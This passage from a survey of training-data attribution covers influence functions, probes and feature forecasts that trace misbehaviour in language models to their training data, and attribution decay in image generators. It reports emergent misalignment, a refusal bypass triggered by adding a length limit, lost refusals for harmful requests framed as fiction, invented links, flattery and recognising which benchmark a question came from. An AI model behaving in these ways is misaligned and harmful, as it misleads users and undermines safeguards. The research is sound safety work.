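In one example from *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) asked a model they had fine-tuned on bad data how to take revenge on someone. It recommended a weapon from the black market and mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. They then used a sparse autoencoder to group the influential training examples by feature. With ordinary influence functions, the top groups were about topics such as legal terms, tax relief and food. With their own method, the top groups were about slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

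The method represents a concept as a direction v in the activity of one of the model's layers. For "evil", researchers can find this direction by comparing the average activity for malicious responses with the average for ordinary ones. If a(x) is the model's activity on a response x, the strength of the concept is:

f = v · a(x)

The gradient of this f then goes into the influence formula, as it did for induction heads. The calculation still requires a response, but it now looks for training texts that strengthened the concept rather than texts that made those words more likely. The remark about identity checks matters only to the extent that it changes activity in the "evil" direction.

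Kowal and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general. Their four datasets contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset, ranked the examples by influence, and retrained the model without the top-ranked ones. Another model scored the responses for evil from 0 to 100. On all four datasets, removing examples by Concept Influence worked better than removing them by ordinary influence functions. Fine-tuning on all the insecure code data produced an evil score of about 1, but fine-tuning on just the most influential examples produced a score roughly ten times as high.

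Calculating gradients for every example is slow, so Kowal and colleagues also tried two shortcuts that use only the model's activity:

| Method | What it calculates for each training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect on the loss of a chosen response | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Effect on the strength of the concept | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | v · (activity on the training answer − activity on the model's own answer) | 142 seconds |
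| Vector filter | v · activity on the training answer | 57 seconds |

The times for the first two methods don't include approximating the Hessian. The shortcuts did well when the training data resembled the bad behaviour, as dangerous medical advice does. On incorrect mathematics, the vector filter sometimes completely failed to find the harmful examples. This makes sense, because a wrong sum isn't obviously evil, even if training on many of them makes a model behave worse.

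On real conversations, the fastest method, the vector filter, did best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. This raised the model's score on a test of conversation and instruction-following from 38 to 67, but also its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they fine-tuned the model on only the 5% of the data that the filter ranked safest, it still scored 67 on the test, and its evil score was 0.8.

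In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simple harmfulness filter might do as well, comparing the two approaches on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, all of them harmful. They used a different method to avoid matches on wording. They had the fine-tuned model answer each of 44 questions ten times, had a judge score the answers, and calculated influence on the contrast between the better and worse answers. This largely cancelled out whatever all ten answers had in common.

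After training on all the advice, Olmo 3 7B gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing the fifth that WildGuard, a harmfulness classifier, rated worst did not change the rate significantly. These effects are fairly small, and even training on only the least influential examples produced a misaligned model. But Paulo and colleagues repeated each test with 12 training runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

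The influence scores also worked best for the model that had produced them, though they carried over to other models to some extent. This suggests that what a model learns from an example depends partly on the model. If so, a person or classifier that reads the data independently of the model will always miss some of what the model learns from it.

### A fault that nobody planted

All these bad datasets were made for research, but in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a fault that arose by accident in Olmo 2 7B. Before preference training, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but if the user added "no more than 50 words", it complied 95% of the time. Other harmless instructions about length or style had a similar effect.

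Xiao and Aranguri looked for training pairs that would shift the model's activity in the same direction as this change in behaviour. They used the model as it was just before preference training and averaged its activity over each response:

behaviour shift = activity on the later model's response − activity on the earlier model's response

data shift = activity on the preferred answer − activity on the rejected answer

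They averaged the behaviour shift over 150 harmful requests to get a single direction, which they call a probe. They then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by the cosine of the angle between each pair's data shift and the probe. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Many of the requests were for crude comic stories, with detailed instructions about the contents.

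As a check, they added the direction to the earlier model's activity. The model then complied with harmful requests, but only when the extra instruction was present, so the probe had captured this particular fault rather than harmfulness in general.

They then changed the data, repeated the preference training and measured how often the new model complied with 120 harmful requests from real users:

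| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Keep those pairs but swap "preferred" and "rejected" | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with answers from four of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% |

This is strong evidence that the preference data caused much of the fault, and that the probe found a good part of the data responsible. Removing 30,000 random pairs had no comparable effect. Ranking the pairs with a language model that judged toxicity, or with a gradient-based influence method, led to smaller reductions, although both did better than the probe when the researchers removed only a few thousand pairs. Swapping the labels made the model slightly worse at mathematics, and both removing pairs and swapping their labels made it a little more likely to refuse harmless requests.

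The largest reduction is the least precise result. Even if the 20 models contributed equally, dropping any four would remove over a third of the pairs. Different ranking methods also selected different sets of four, so the result does not show that these particular models were the source.

Running the probe over the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the language model. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe, for which Xiao and Aranguri generated and scored well over a million responses to find their 150 requests. The fault was also quite narrow, and Rosser and Lee found in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* that filtering often has very little effect on broader habits of Olmo models.

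### Forecasting what preference training will strengthen

Xiao and Aranguri set out to trace a fault they already knew about. A larger team at the same company, Goodfire, tried to find such faults before training. Goodfire announced the method in June 2026 in *Predictive Data Debugging*, and Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) describe it in full in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. Their main test case was Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3.

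They began with a model that had not yet had preference training and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activity into features. They ran every preferred and rejected answer through it and grouped features that tend to be active together, such as those for refusing a request. Separately, they grouped pairs whose answers had similar content. For each pair, a feature counts as +1 if it is active only in the preferred answer, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The forecast for a group of features is:

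forecast = average count in one group of pairs − average count in all other pairs

Suppose the average for the refusal features is −0.30 in pairs about crimes in fictional worlds and +0.05 in all other pairs. Subtracting the second from the first gives a forecast of −0.35, so preference training should make the model less willing to refuse such requests. The subtraction is necessary because preferred answers may, for example, be longer, which makes all kinds of features more likely to be active in them.

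Bhalla and colleagues then did the preference training and compared the model's responses before and after. The forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the groups of features changed (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method starts from groups of similar prompts and can find habits that appear only in a narrow context. Its R² was 0.58, partly because such a group often contains only about 0.1% of the data.

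An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but it measures how well the forecasts match changes in features, not changes in behaviour that a user would recognise. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so it is unclear how well the forecasts would hold for very different requests. Another language model wrote the descriptions of the groups, and the researchers checked them by reading examples.

The most important forecast was that the model would refuse fewer harmful requests. In many Dolci pairs, the preferred answer complies with a harmful request because it is presented as fiction, and the rejected answer refuses. Standard safety tests confirmed that preference training made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The same happened with four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, though the team trained the largest on a different preference dataset. Ai2 (2026), which created Dolci, says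 that Goodfire traced part of the drop in refusals to these pairs.

Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to prevent the loss. The most reliable was to change the reward in preference training:

new reward = old reward − λ × strength of the unwanted concept

Reversing the sign makes the same formula encourage a concept, in this case refusal. The retrained models refused harmful requests more often and kept much of the improvement in general ability. This is useful to a developer, but weaker evidence about the source than retraining without the suspect pairs, because a strong enough reward for refusing could make up for a loss of refusals whatever had caused it.

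Bhalla and colleagues also deliberately gave a model a fault, training it to talk about goblins as OpenAI's models had learned to do. They rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts in the fine-tuning data, and created new pairs for 5% of the prompts in the separate preference data, so that the desired answers mentioned goblins. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions. Goodfire reports that its method found the problem and fixed it. In the experiment the paper describes, however, the researchers had another language model write answers with and without goblins, and built the goblin direction from those. Because they already knew what they were looking for, the experiment is a better test of whether the method can fix a problem than of whether it can find one.

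The method found a group of Dolci pairs about characters who relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. The preferred answers describe the scene in vivid detail, while the rejected ones are polite refusals. After preference training, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. This is better evidence that the method can find the unexpected, since hardly anyone would have thought to test for this behavior.

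Bhalla and colleagues found some faults more easily than they could fix them. After preference training, the model gave more web links when asked about sensitive topics, and nearly all of the links were invented. It also flattered users who asked nonsensical questions about physics, became better at recognising which benchmark a question came from, and wrote more fan fiction of the pond kind. The researchers reduced all four habits on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and it was only partial.

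They think these habits are hard to remove because each overlaps with others. In another experiment, they tried to suppress one kind of formatting at a time, such as bold text or emojis, and the other kinds usually declined too. Flattery about physics is hard to change on its own because the model tends to flatter in general. That tendency was already strong before preference training, and the preference data contained few other clear examples of it.

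The fan fiction probably has an earlier source too. When Bhalla and colleagues removed the relevant preference pairs, training still made the model somewhat more likely to write such stories. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the example answers from the previous stage of training. Other preference pairs that encouraged fan fiction in general may have strengthened what the model had learned from those examples.

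Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Silico, a model-development platform that includes these techniques. However, the Dolci data and the Olmo models are public, so other researchers can repeat the experiments.

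## The view that at scale most outputs have no single source

Researchers use influence scores, corpus searches and probes to look for the training data behind an output. Dai and Gifford (2026) argue in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* that the outputs of image generators trained on enough data often have no single source.

Suppose a model makes a picture of a lighthouse. A researcher retrains the model without one of the paintings in its training data, keeps everything else the same, and gets the same picture. That painting can't have been responsible for it. If removing any other painting instead also leaves the picture unchanged, no single painting was responsible.

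This claim is stronger than the claim that current methods fail. A researcher who searches a corpus and finds nothing may need a better method. But if the model would produce the same picture whichever source was missing from its training data, then no single source made the difference, and no method can find one that did.

The argument relies on the leave-one-out effect, which researchers usually estimate because measuring it takes a new training run for every source. Dai and Gifford at MIT avoided the retraining by building a different kind of model.

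### An ensemble with removable parts

They worked with diffusion models, the dominant kind of image generator. In training, a program adds random noise to images and the model learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and uses the model's predictions to remove it in small steps.

Dai and Gifford replaced the single model with an ensemble of separately trained models and averaged their predictions at every step. Each model is trained on only some of the sources, so switching off the models trained on a particular source removes that source from the ensemble.

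A source can be a single image, all the photographs of one person or all the works of one artist. Each source gets a code of ones and zeros that says which members see it. With four members and two ones in each code, there are six possible codes:

| Source | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
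| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To remove source A, the program switches off members 1 and 2. Member 3 was trained on B, D and F, and member 4 on C, E and F, so together they cover every source except A. The removal is exact because A never affected their parameters. Another source would disappear with A only if members 1 and 2 were the only ones trained on it, and it would then have the same code as A.

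For an even number of members *n*, with half of them seeing each source, the number of possible codes is:

number of sources = n! / ((n/2)! × (n/2)!)

With four members this gives 24 / (2 × 2) = 6. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the study, mostly used 22 members, which is enough for 705,432 sources. Thirty-four members would be enough for over two billion. Each extra member roughly doubles the number of sources that can be covered, so the number of members needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sources.

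To see what a source contributed to a picture, the program makes the picture again without that source, starting from the same noise and using the same prompt if there is one. The counterfactual radius is the largest change that the loss of any one source produces:

radius = largest distance between the picture and any version made without one source

If the radius is small, no source made much difference on its own. Measuring the radius takes a lot of computation, because for a model trained on 50,000 separate images, the program has to make 50,000 new versions of each picture it tests.

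### What happened as the training sets grew

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, including handwritten digits, photographs of celebrities and paintings. They then measured the radius of 25 to 100 pictures from each ensemble. Their main measures of distance were a comparison of pixels and a comparison of what the images show, using a model called OpenCLIP. On both measures, the average radius fell as the number of training images N increased, roughly following a power law:

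average radius ≈ a / N^b

Here *a* and *b* are positive constants fitted to the results. In a power law, every tenfold increase in N divides the radius by the same factor. Dai and Gifford call this decline attribution decay. The formula fits the pixel distances well (R² = 0.85) and the OpenCLIP distances less well (R² = 0.59). The radius also fell when each source was a person or an artist rather than a single image.

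An ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks made a picture whose closest training image was *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century painting that may be by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's works, the ensemble made a clearly different picture. Another ensemble, trained on 50,000 artworks, made a picture whose closest training image was a view of Castel Gandolfo by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's paintings hardly changed the picture.

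Similarity is therefore a poor guide to the source when the training set is large. To measure this, Dai and Gifford traced each picture to the most similar source, removed that source from the ensemble and made the picture again. If the new picture was still most similar to the removed source, they concluded that the match had been false. After correcting for chance changes, they found that false matches became more common as the training sets grew.

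A single image is a smaller share of a larger dataset, so removing it might matter less for that reason alone. To test this, Dai and Gifford split datasets of digit images, which varied in size, into 96 sources each, so that removing one source always took out about 1% of the images. The radius still fell as the datasets grew from 256 to 8,192 images. It also fell in models that follow text prompts.

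However, nearly all the pictures changed a little. Dai and Gifford found a radius of exactly zero for only 14 of 3,731 pictures, all from an ensemble that drew digits in pure black and white. That ensemble's test was also easier than the others, because each removal switched off two of its 20 members instead of half. For the other pictures, "unattributable" means that the changes were smaller than some threshold, which somebody has to choose.

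### Does the result depend on the ensemble?

Ordinary image generators are not built this way, and averaging might itself weaken the effect of a source, since half the members were not trained on it. Dai and Gifford therefore repeated the test with 1,282 separately trained diffusion models. They used two sets of handwritten digits, one of 256 images and one of 1,024. For each set, they trained one model on all the images, then a separate model for each image with that image left out. The radius was again smaller for the larger set.

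So the ensemble did not create the decay. But this check covers only small, simple images and a fourfold increase in data, while commercial generators may train on a billion images. The 2024 version extrapolated the trend to 100 million images, about 600 times as many as in the largest set it used, and predicted changes that people would barely notice.

Switching off half the ensemble's members can change a picture even if the missing source had nothing to do with it. Members trained on few images probably disagree more, so some of the large radius for small training sets may come from losing half the ensemble. A small radius is still good evidence, because it shows that a model that never saw the source makes nearly the same picture. The power law is less reliable as a measure of how fast a source's own influence declines.

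*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) provides independent support for this view without using an ensemble. The researchers trained two diffusion models on separate sets of celebrity photographs. With up to 100 photographs each, the models reproduced their training images. With about 100,000 each, the two models made nearly identical faces from the same starting noise, even though they had no training photographs in common, and these faces did not resemble photographs in either set.

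Some outputs do have a single source even at large scale. Dai and Gifford note that generators trained on about a billion images have produced near-copies of training images, though only about once in a million pictures.

### Unnecessary alone, necessary together

Suppose two people push a car, each hard enough to move it alone. The car would still have moved if either had stayed at home, so by the leave-one-out test neither was responsible, even though it would not have moved if both had stayed at home.

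If a training set contains 500 nearly identical photographs of a bridge, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though removing all 500 could leave the model unable to draw the bridge.

Kadkhodaie's result illustrates the problem. A model trained on both sets of celebrities would very probably make much the same face as a model trained on either set alone. If so, each half of the data would be unnecessary and would fail the test, even though the two halves are all the data the model has and the face must come from some of it.

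Philosophers call this overdetermination. In *Overdetermining Causes*, Schaffer (2003) discusses two vandals whose rocks hit a window at the same moment. If an event counts as a cause only when the effect would not have happened without it, then neither throw broke the window, and only the two together did. Schaffer argues that each throw was a cause. Knowing about one throw is enough to predict and explain the broken window, and a judge would not excuse a vandal because someone else also threw a rock.

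Other philosophers prefer the collective answer, among them David Lewis, whose theory of causation Dai and Gifford cite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reports that decades of debate have cast doubt on any simple test of this kind. On both answers, though, the rocks broke the window. Dai and Gifford's results show that usually no single source was necessary for a picture, but not that the sources, together or individually, played no part in it.

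Dai and Gifford accept some of this, saying that their results concern single sources and don't rule out tracing outputs to larger groups. They think other researchers report success because those researchers usually test their methods by removing a lot of influential data at once. Xiao and Aranguri's experiments on preference data fit this description, since they removed 30,000 pairs to reduce harmful answers. Dai and Gifford still maintain that better methods won't trace most outputs to one image, person or artist.

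They also suspect that decay occurs because a training set contains the same useful information many times over. This is close to the objection that, at scale, most outputs have no single source. If they are right, removing duplicates from a dataset could make a model's outputs easier to trace.

In an article by Yavuz (2026), *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Dai says that the model would not exist if every artist withdrew their work. He also suggests that a model might produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* without training on any of Hockney's works, because parodies and other traces of the painting could remain in the data. Removing all of one artist's work may therefore not remove everything the model learned from it.

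The difference matters in copyright disputes. A company could show that removing one artist's work from the training data leaves a picture unchanged, and argue that it owes that artist nothing. It could make the same argument to every other artist, including those whose work the model needs as a group. Dai calls it ironic that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is".

### Shares of responsibility and groups of sources

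Responsibility can also come in degrees. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure that depends on how much else would have to change before the outcome depended on one particular cause:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + smallest number of other changes needed)

If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch sides before any one of the remaining votes decided the result. Each voter's responsibility is therefore 1/6. According to *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), it is 1/501 in a vote of 1,001 to 0. Likewise, if a model needs to have seen only one of the 500 photographs to draw the bridge, each photograph's responsibility is 1/500.

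On this measure, a source's share can become tiny without disappearing, which seems to describe attribution decay better than saying that the source had no influence. But calculating the shares for a real dataset would require testing an enormous number of combinations of sources. Dai and Gifford never removed several sources at once, which they list as a limitation of their 2024 study.

Researchers can more easily test groups chosen in advance. When Dai and Gifford treated each kind of digit or clothing as one source and removed it, their ensembles generally produced fewer images of that kind, as did retrained models. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) looked for the group that mattered most to each picture. They trained a diffusion model on ten object classes, then trained ten more models, each without one of the classes. They took the main source of a picture to be the class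 whose absence most reduced the picture's estimated probability.

This took over 200 hours of computation, so they developed a shortcut that briefly trains the full model to forget one group. The shortcut took about two hours and identified the same main class as retraining for 72.7% of pictures, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. With 16 artistic styles, it matched retraining for 45.6% of pictures, compared with 33.8% for choosing the most similar style.

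These results are compatible with attribution decay, because a whole class or style can matter even if no single image does. The method also ranks one group first for every picture, even when no group made much difference, and it does not show how the picture itself would have changed.

### Has anyone tested this on text?

No one seems to have tested directly for attribution decay in generated text. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) calls it an open question whether large language models show the same decay. Dai and Gifford think other kinds of model probably do, since repetition is a property of the data rather than of the model.

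The closest evidence comes from Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*. They trained simple classifiers on between 100 and 1,000 film reviews and measured how much adding one more review reduced the overall error. For a training set of *k* reviews, the average contribution of review *z* was about:

contribution of z ≈ c(z) / k^α(z)

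The constants *c* and *α* differ from one review to another. In the experiments, *α* was often between 1 and 1.5, so ten times as much data reduced a typical example's contribution to between a tenth and about a thirtieth of its previous size. The pattern of decline is similar, but these classifiers don't generate text. An example can also have almost no effect on the overall error and still determine the answer to a particular question.

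*LoRIF* (2026) reports real leave-one-out tests on GPT-2 small, an early language model. The researchers removed 50 passages one at a time from a training set of 1,024 and repeated the experiment 50 times to average out chance, which took 2,550 training runs. They used only one size of training set, so the results can't show whether a passage's effect shrinks as the data grows.

Text provides a good example of joint causes. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues retrained a model without any exact copies of certain passages. It could still complete many of them, but in most cases only because similar text remained in the data.

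A direct test would train ensembles of language models on corpora of different sizes and measure how their answers change when each document's influence is removed. The results would probably depend on the question, because some information appears in millions of documents and some in only one. If repetition causes the decay, a model's answer about an obscure village could still depend on one page among billions, even though its grammar may not depend on any particular page.

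## Do influence scores find the data that taught the behaviour?

An influence score estimates how a model's behaviour would change if a text had been missing from its training data. Defenders say this is a real causal effect that anyone with enough computing power could check by retraining. Critics answer that the formula makes assumptions that are false for neural networks, so a high score may show only that two texts have similar gradients. Most of the evidence comes from small models, because they are practical to retrain. This evidence suggests that the top-ranked texts are usually related to the behaviour, though often not in the way a reader would expect.

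### Which question the formula answers

The formula assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of the loss, which is hardly ever true of a neural network. In 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence scores with the results of retraining, found that the two often disagreed, and called the scores fragile. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, looked for the reason and found five sources of disagreement:

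- Retraining starts again from the beginning and may end at a different low point, while the formula describes a small move away from the finished model.
- Damping, the constant that researchers add to the curvature, holds the estimate close to the finished model.
- The finished model was still improving when training stopped, so more training changes it for reasons unrelated to the missing example.
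- The formula treats a curved response as a straight line.
- Computers only approximate the inverse of the Hessian.

In the neural networks they tested, including a small language model, the starting point, the damping and the early stop caused most of the disagreement. None of these is a mistake in the calculation. They mean that the formula answers a modified question, which Grosse and colleagues later adopted for large language models: how would the finished model change if it had to fit one example worse but otherwise stay much the same? The answer is the set of parameters that minimises:

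change in predictions − ε × loss on the example + (λ/2) × (distance from the finished parameters)²

Here ε is 1/n for removing one of n examples, and λ is the damping. Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training images, one at a time, and checked whether influence scores ranked the effects of these deletions correctly. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated.

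| Network | Retraining from the beginning | More training from the finished model | The modified question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

These figures are rough because they rest on only 20 deletions per network, but the scores clearly failed to predict the results of retraining from scratch. Bae and colleagues think the modified question is good enough for jobs such as finding mislabelled images. It is less useful for finding where a behaviour came from, because that depends on what a model would do if it had never seen the text, and the modified question starts from a model that has already learned from it.

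*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the troublesome inverse by using statistics about many slightly different versions of the finished model. A training text counts as influential if the loss on it and the loss on the query tend to rise and fall together across these versions. The method works for models with billions of parameters, but it too describes only models close to the finished one.

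### How noisy is retraining?

Two training runs on the same data produce different models if their random seeds differ. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats training as drawing one model at random from the distribution of models the data could produce. Removing one text from a big dataset changes this distribution only slightly, and comparing one run with the text to one without it can't reveal the change.

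A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. For the shift in the average result to be twice its standard error, a researcher needs about this many runs with the text, and as many again without it:

runs ≈ 8 × (standard deviation between runs / shift)²

If the shift is a tenth of the standard deviation, that makes 800 runs of each kind. Mlodozeniec and colleagues write, "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy". On this view, some of the poor results for influence scores reflect noise in the test.

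Researchers can reduce the noise by pairing the runs. In its leave-one-out experiment on GPT-2 small, *LoRIF* used the same starting parameters and data order for the runs with and without a passage, which cancelled out much of the chance variation. It also chose the 50 passages at random before any scores existed, so the test covered unimportant passages as well as highly ranked ones.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose that influence scores should predict how the whole distribution of trained models changes, not just the average. Some training examples hardly affect the average but do affect how much the runs differ. Using influence functions, they identified images of handwritten digits whose removal should make training results more consistent, and retraining confirmed the prediction. This matters for tracing because an ability may appear in some runs and not in others, as experiments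 on long addition showed. A text could make such an ability more likely without being necessary or sufficient for it.

They also proved that the formula doesn't need a single lowest point. Under certain conditions, the result of following every update of a training run approaches the formula's result as training goes on, except for a component that the formula can't capture, which was tiny in their tests. The conditions include steps that shrink at a suitable rate and a run that settles quickly into some low point. In a small model that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two results reached about 0.9 late in training. This answers one of the critics' objections well, but not the objection that developers stop training early.

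### Errors in following the training run

Methods that follow the training run do not have to assume that it has finished, but they make other errors. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured these errors in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* by leaving an example out of a single update, repeating the rest of the run and comparing the result with the method's estimate.

The largest avoidable error came from the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Existing methods assumed the simple rule in which each step is proportional to the gradient. Most developers use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and adjusts the step for each parameter accordingly. An example therefore goes on affecting later steps through these averages. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the calculation that takes this into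 account:

| Model and training | Learning rate | Rank correlation, simple rule | Rank correlation, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
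| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A higher learning rate means larger steps, which make the straight-line approximation worse, and the errors add up over later updates. Estimates were almost perfect for examples near the end of a run but much poorer for early ones. This is a problem for tracing a text from early in a pretraining run of a million updates. The near-perfect predictions that Ilyas and Engstrom got from MAGIC don't contradict this, because they used training procedures that respond smoothly to small changes, and Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC.

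### Do the scores recover text known to matter?

All these tests measure whether a score predicts a number. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues reported experiments on whether high scores identify the text that taught a model an ability. They removed all the text with a certain property from the training data, confirmed that a model trained without it lacked the corresponding ability, and then checked whether influence scores for a model trained on all the data pointed to the removed text.

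They trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, using GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters) for the smaller runs and GPT-2 medium (roughly three times as big) for the larger ones. Four of the properties were grammatical patterns, which they found with a program that analyses sentence structure. To test for an ability, they checked whether the model gave a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a nearly identical incorrect one.

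For facts, the researchers used relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They deleted every sentence that mentioned both entities. If an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions in the corpus, they also deleted the sentences that mentioned only that entity. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first in three different wordings.

To rank the training sentences, they subtracted one influence score from another:

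contrast = influence on the correct sentence − influence on the incorrect sentence

This cancels out whatever the two sentences have in common. They tried GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC on a sample of 5 million sentences, using only test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. Precision is the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the property. The grammar figures are from the largest model.

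| Property | Accuracy with all the text | Accuracy without it | Best precision of influence scores | BM25, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | Lower |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | Up to 51% | Lower |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | Up to 51% | About equal |
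| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | Lower |

Guessing gives 50% on the grammar test, so removing the text eliminated three of the four abilities, as far as this test can show. The exception was "there are", where the filter probably missed some sentences.

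K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while GradSim was the weakest. BM25 scored perfectly on "himself" because the correct and incorrect sentences differ only in that word, so searching for it is enough. Contrasting the two sentences puts BM25 at a disadvantage on facts, because subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves a search for France, which doesn't separate sentences about both Paris and France from sentences about France alone. BM25 did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence only. This agrees with the larger study by Chang and colleagues, in which BM25 was far better at finding passages that state a fact.

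Outside such a test, a researcher often has no incorrect sentence whose score can be subtracted. Ranking training data by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for "there are", for "which" questions and for facts, but it was not enough for "anymore" or "himself".

Most of the top-ranked sentences without the grammatical pattern were still related to it. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues describe a separate 2026 study that gives some evidence that such sentences do help. For 15 grammatical patterns, Dai and colleagues removed influential sentences that their filters for the pattern had not matched, and accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of random sentences.

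The results for facts are harder to interpret. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences that K-FAC ranked in the top ten mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Chang and colleagues also found that passages could influence an answer without stating the fact, so a sentence that mentions only Paris may have influenced the answer "Paris is the capital of France", even though a person looking for the source would probably dismiss it.

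The model trained on the full Wikipedia text got about 660 of the tested facts right, and the filtered model got only 261 of these wrong. It still got the rest right without the sentences that seemed to teach them, though the filter may have missed some alternative names. The precision figures are also stricter than the filter, because they count a sentence as correct only if it mentions both entities, while the researchers also removed many sentences that mention only one. Some of the apparent misses may therefore be sentences the researchers removed.

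Other misses seem to be faults of the method. About 22% of the top-ranked sentences for facts were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to the common practice of ignoring gradient length, which gives a single mention of a name more weight in a very short text.

In this test, the best so far, influence scores did find relevant text in pretraining data, though the result has limits. Only a tiny share of the sample mentioned both entities of any given fact, so a precision of 26% is far better than chance. However, each model had only one training run, and the researchers deliberately chose patterns that seemed to depend on identifiable sentences. An ability such as planning an essay has no such sentences to remove. Precision for "himself" also fell as the training data grew, which is a reason for caution about much larger models.

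### Do different methods agree?

If methods measured the same causal effect well, they would rank the training texts in a similar order. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on five kinds of task. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activity, similarity of meaning as measured by a separate model, or shared words.

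Methods agreed moderately well when they used the same kind of information, but little when they used different kinds. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two texts another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. Between different kinds, it exceeded 65% only when one method compared words and the other compared meanings.

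Schoenegger and Roth suggest that two methods can agree on which of two texts matters more even when their full rankings hardly correlate. This claim needs care. If τ is Kendall's rank correlation, a standard measure of how well two rankings agree, then, leaving ties aside:

share of pairs in the same order = (1 + τ)/2

High agreement on pairs therefore implies a high correlation, unless the fitted prediction can reverse a method's ranking. In their test it could, because the researchers fitted the prediction separately for each query, so a method that ranked every text in exactly the reverse order would have scored 100%.

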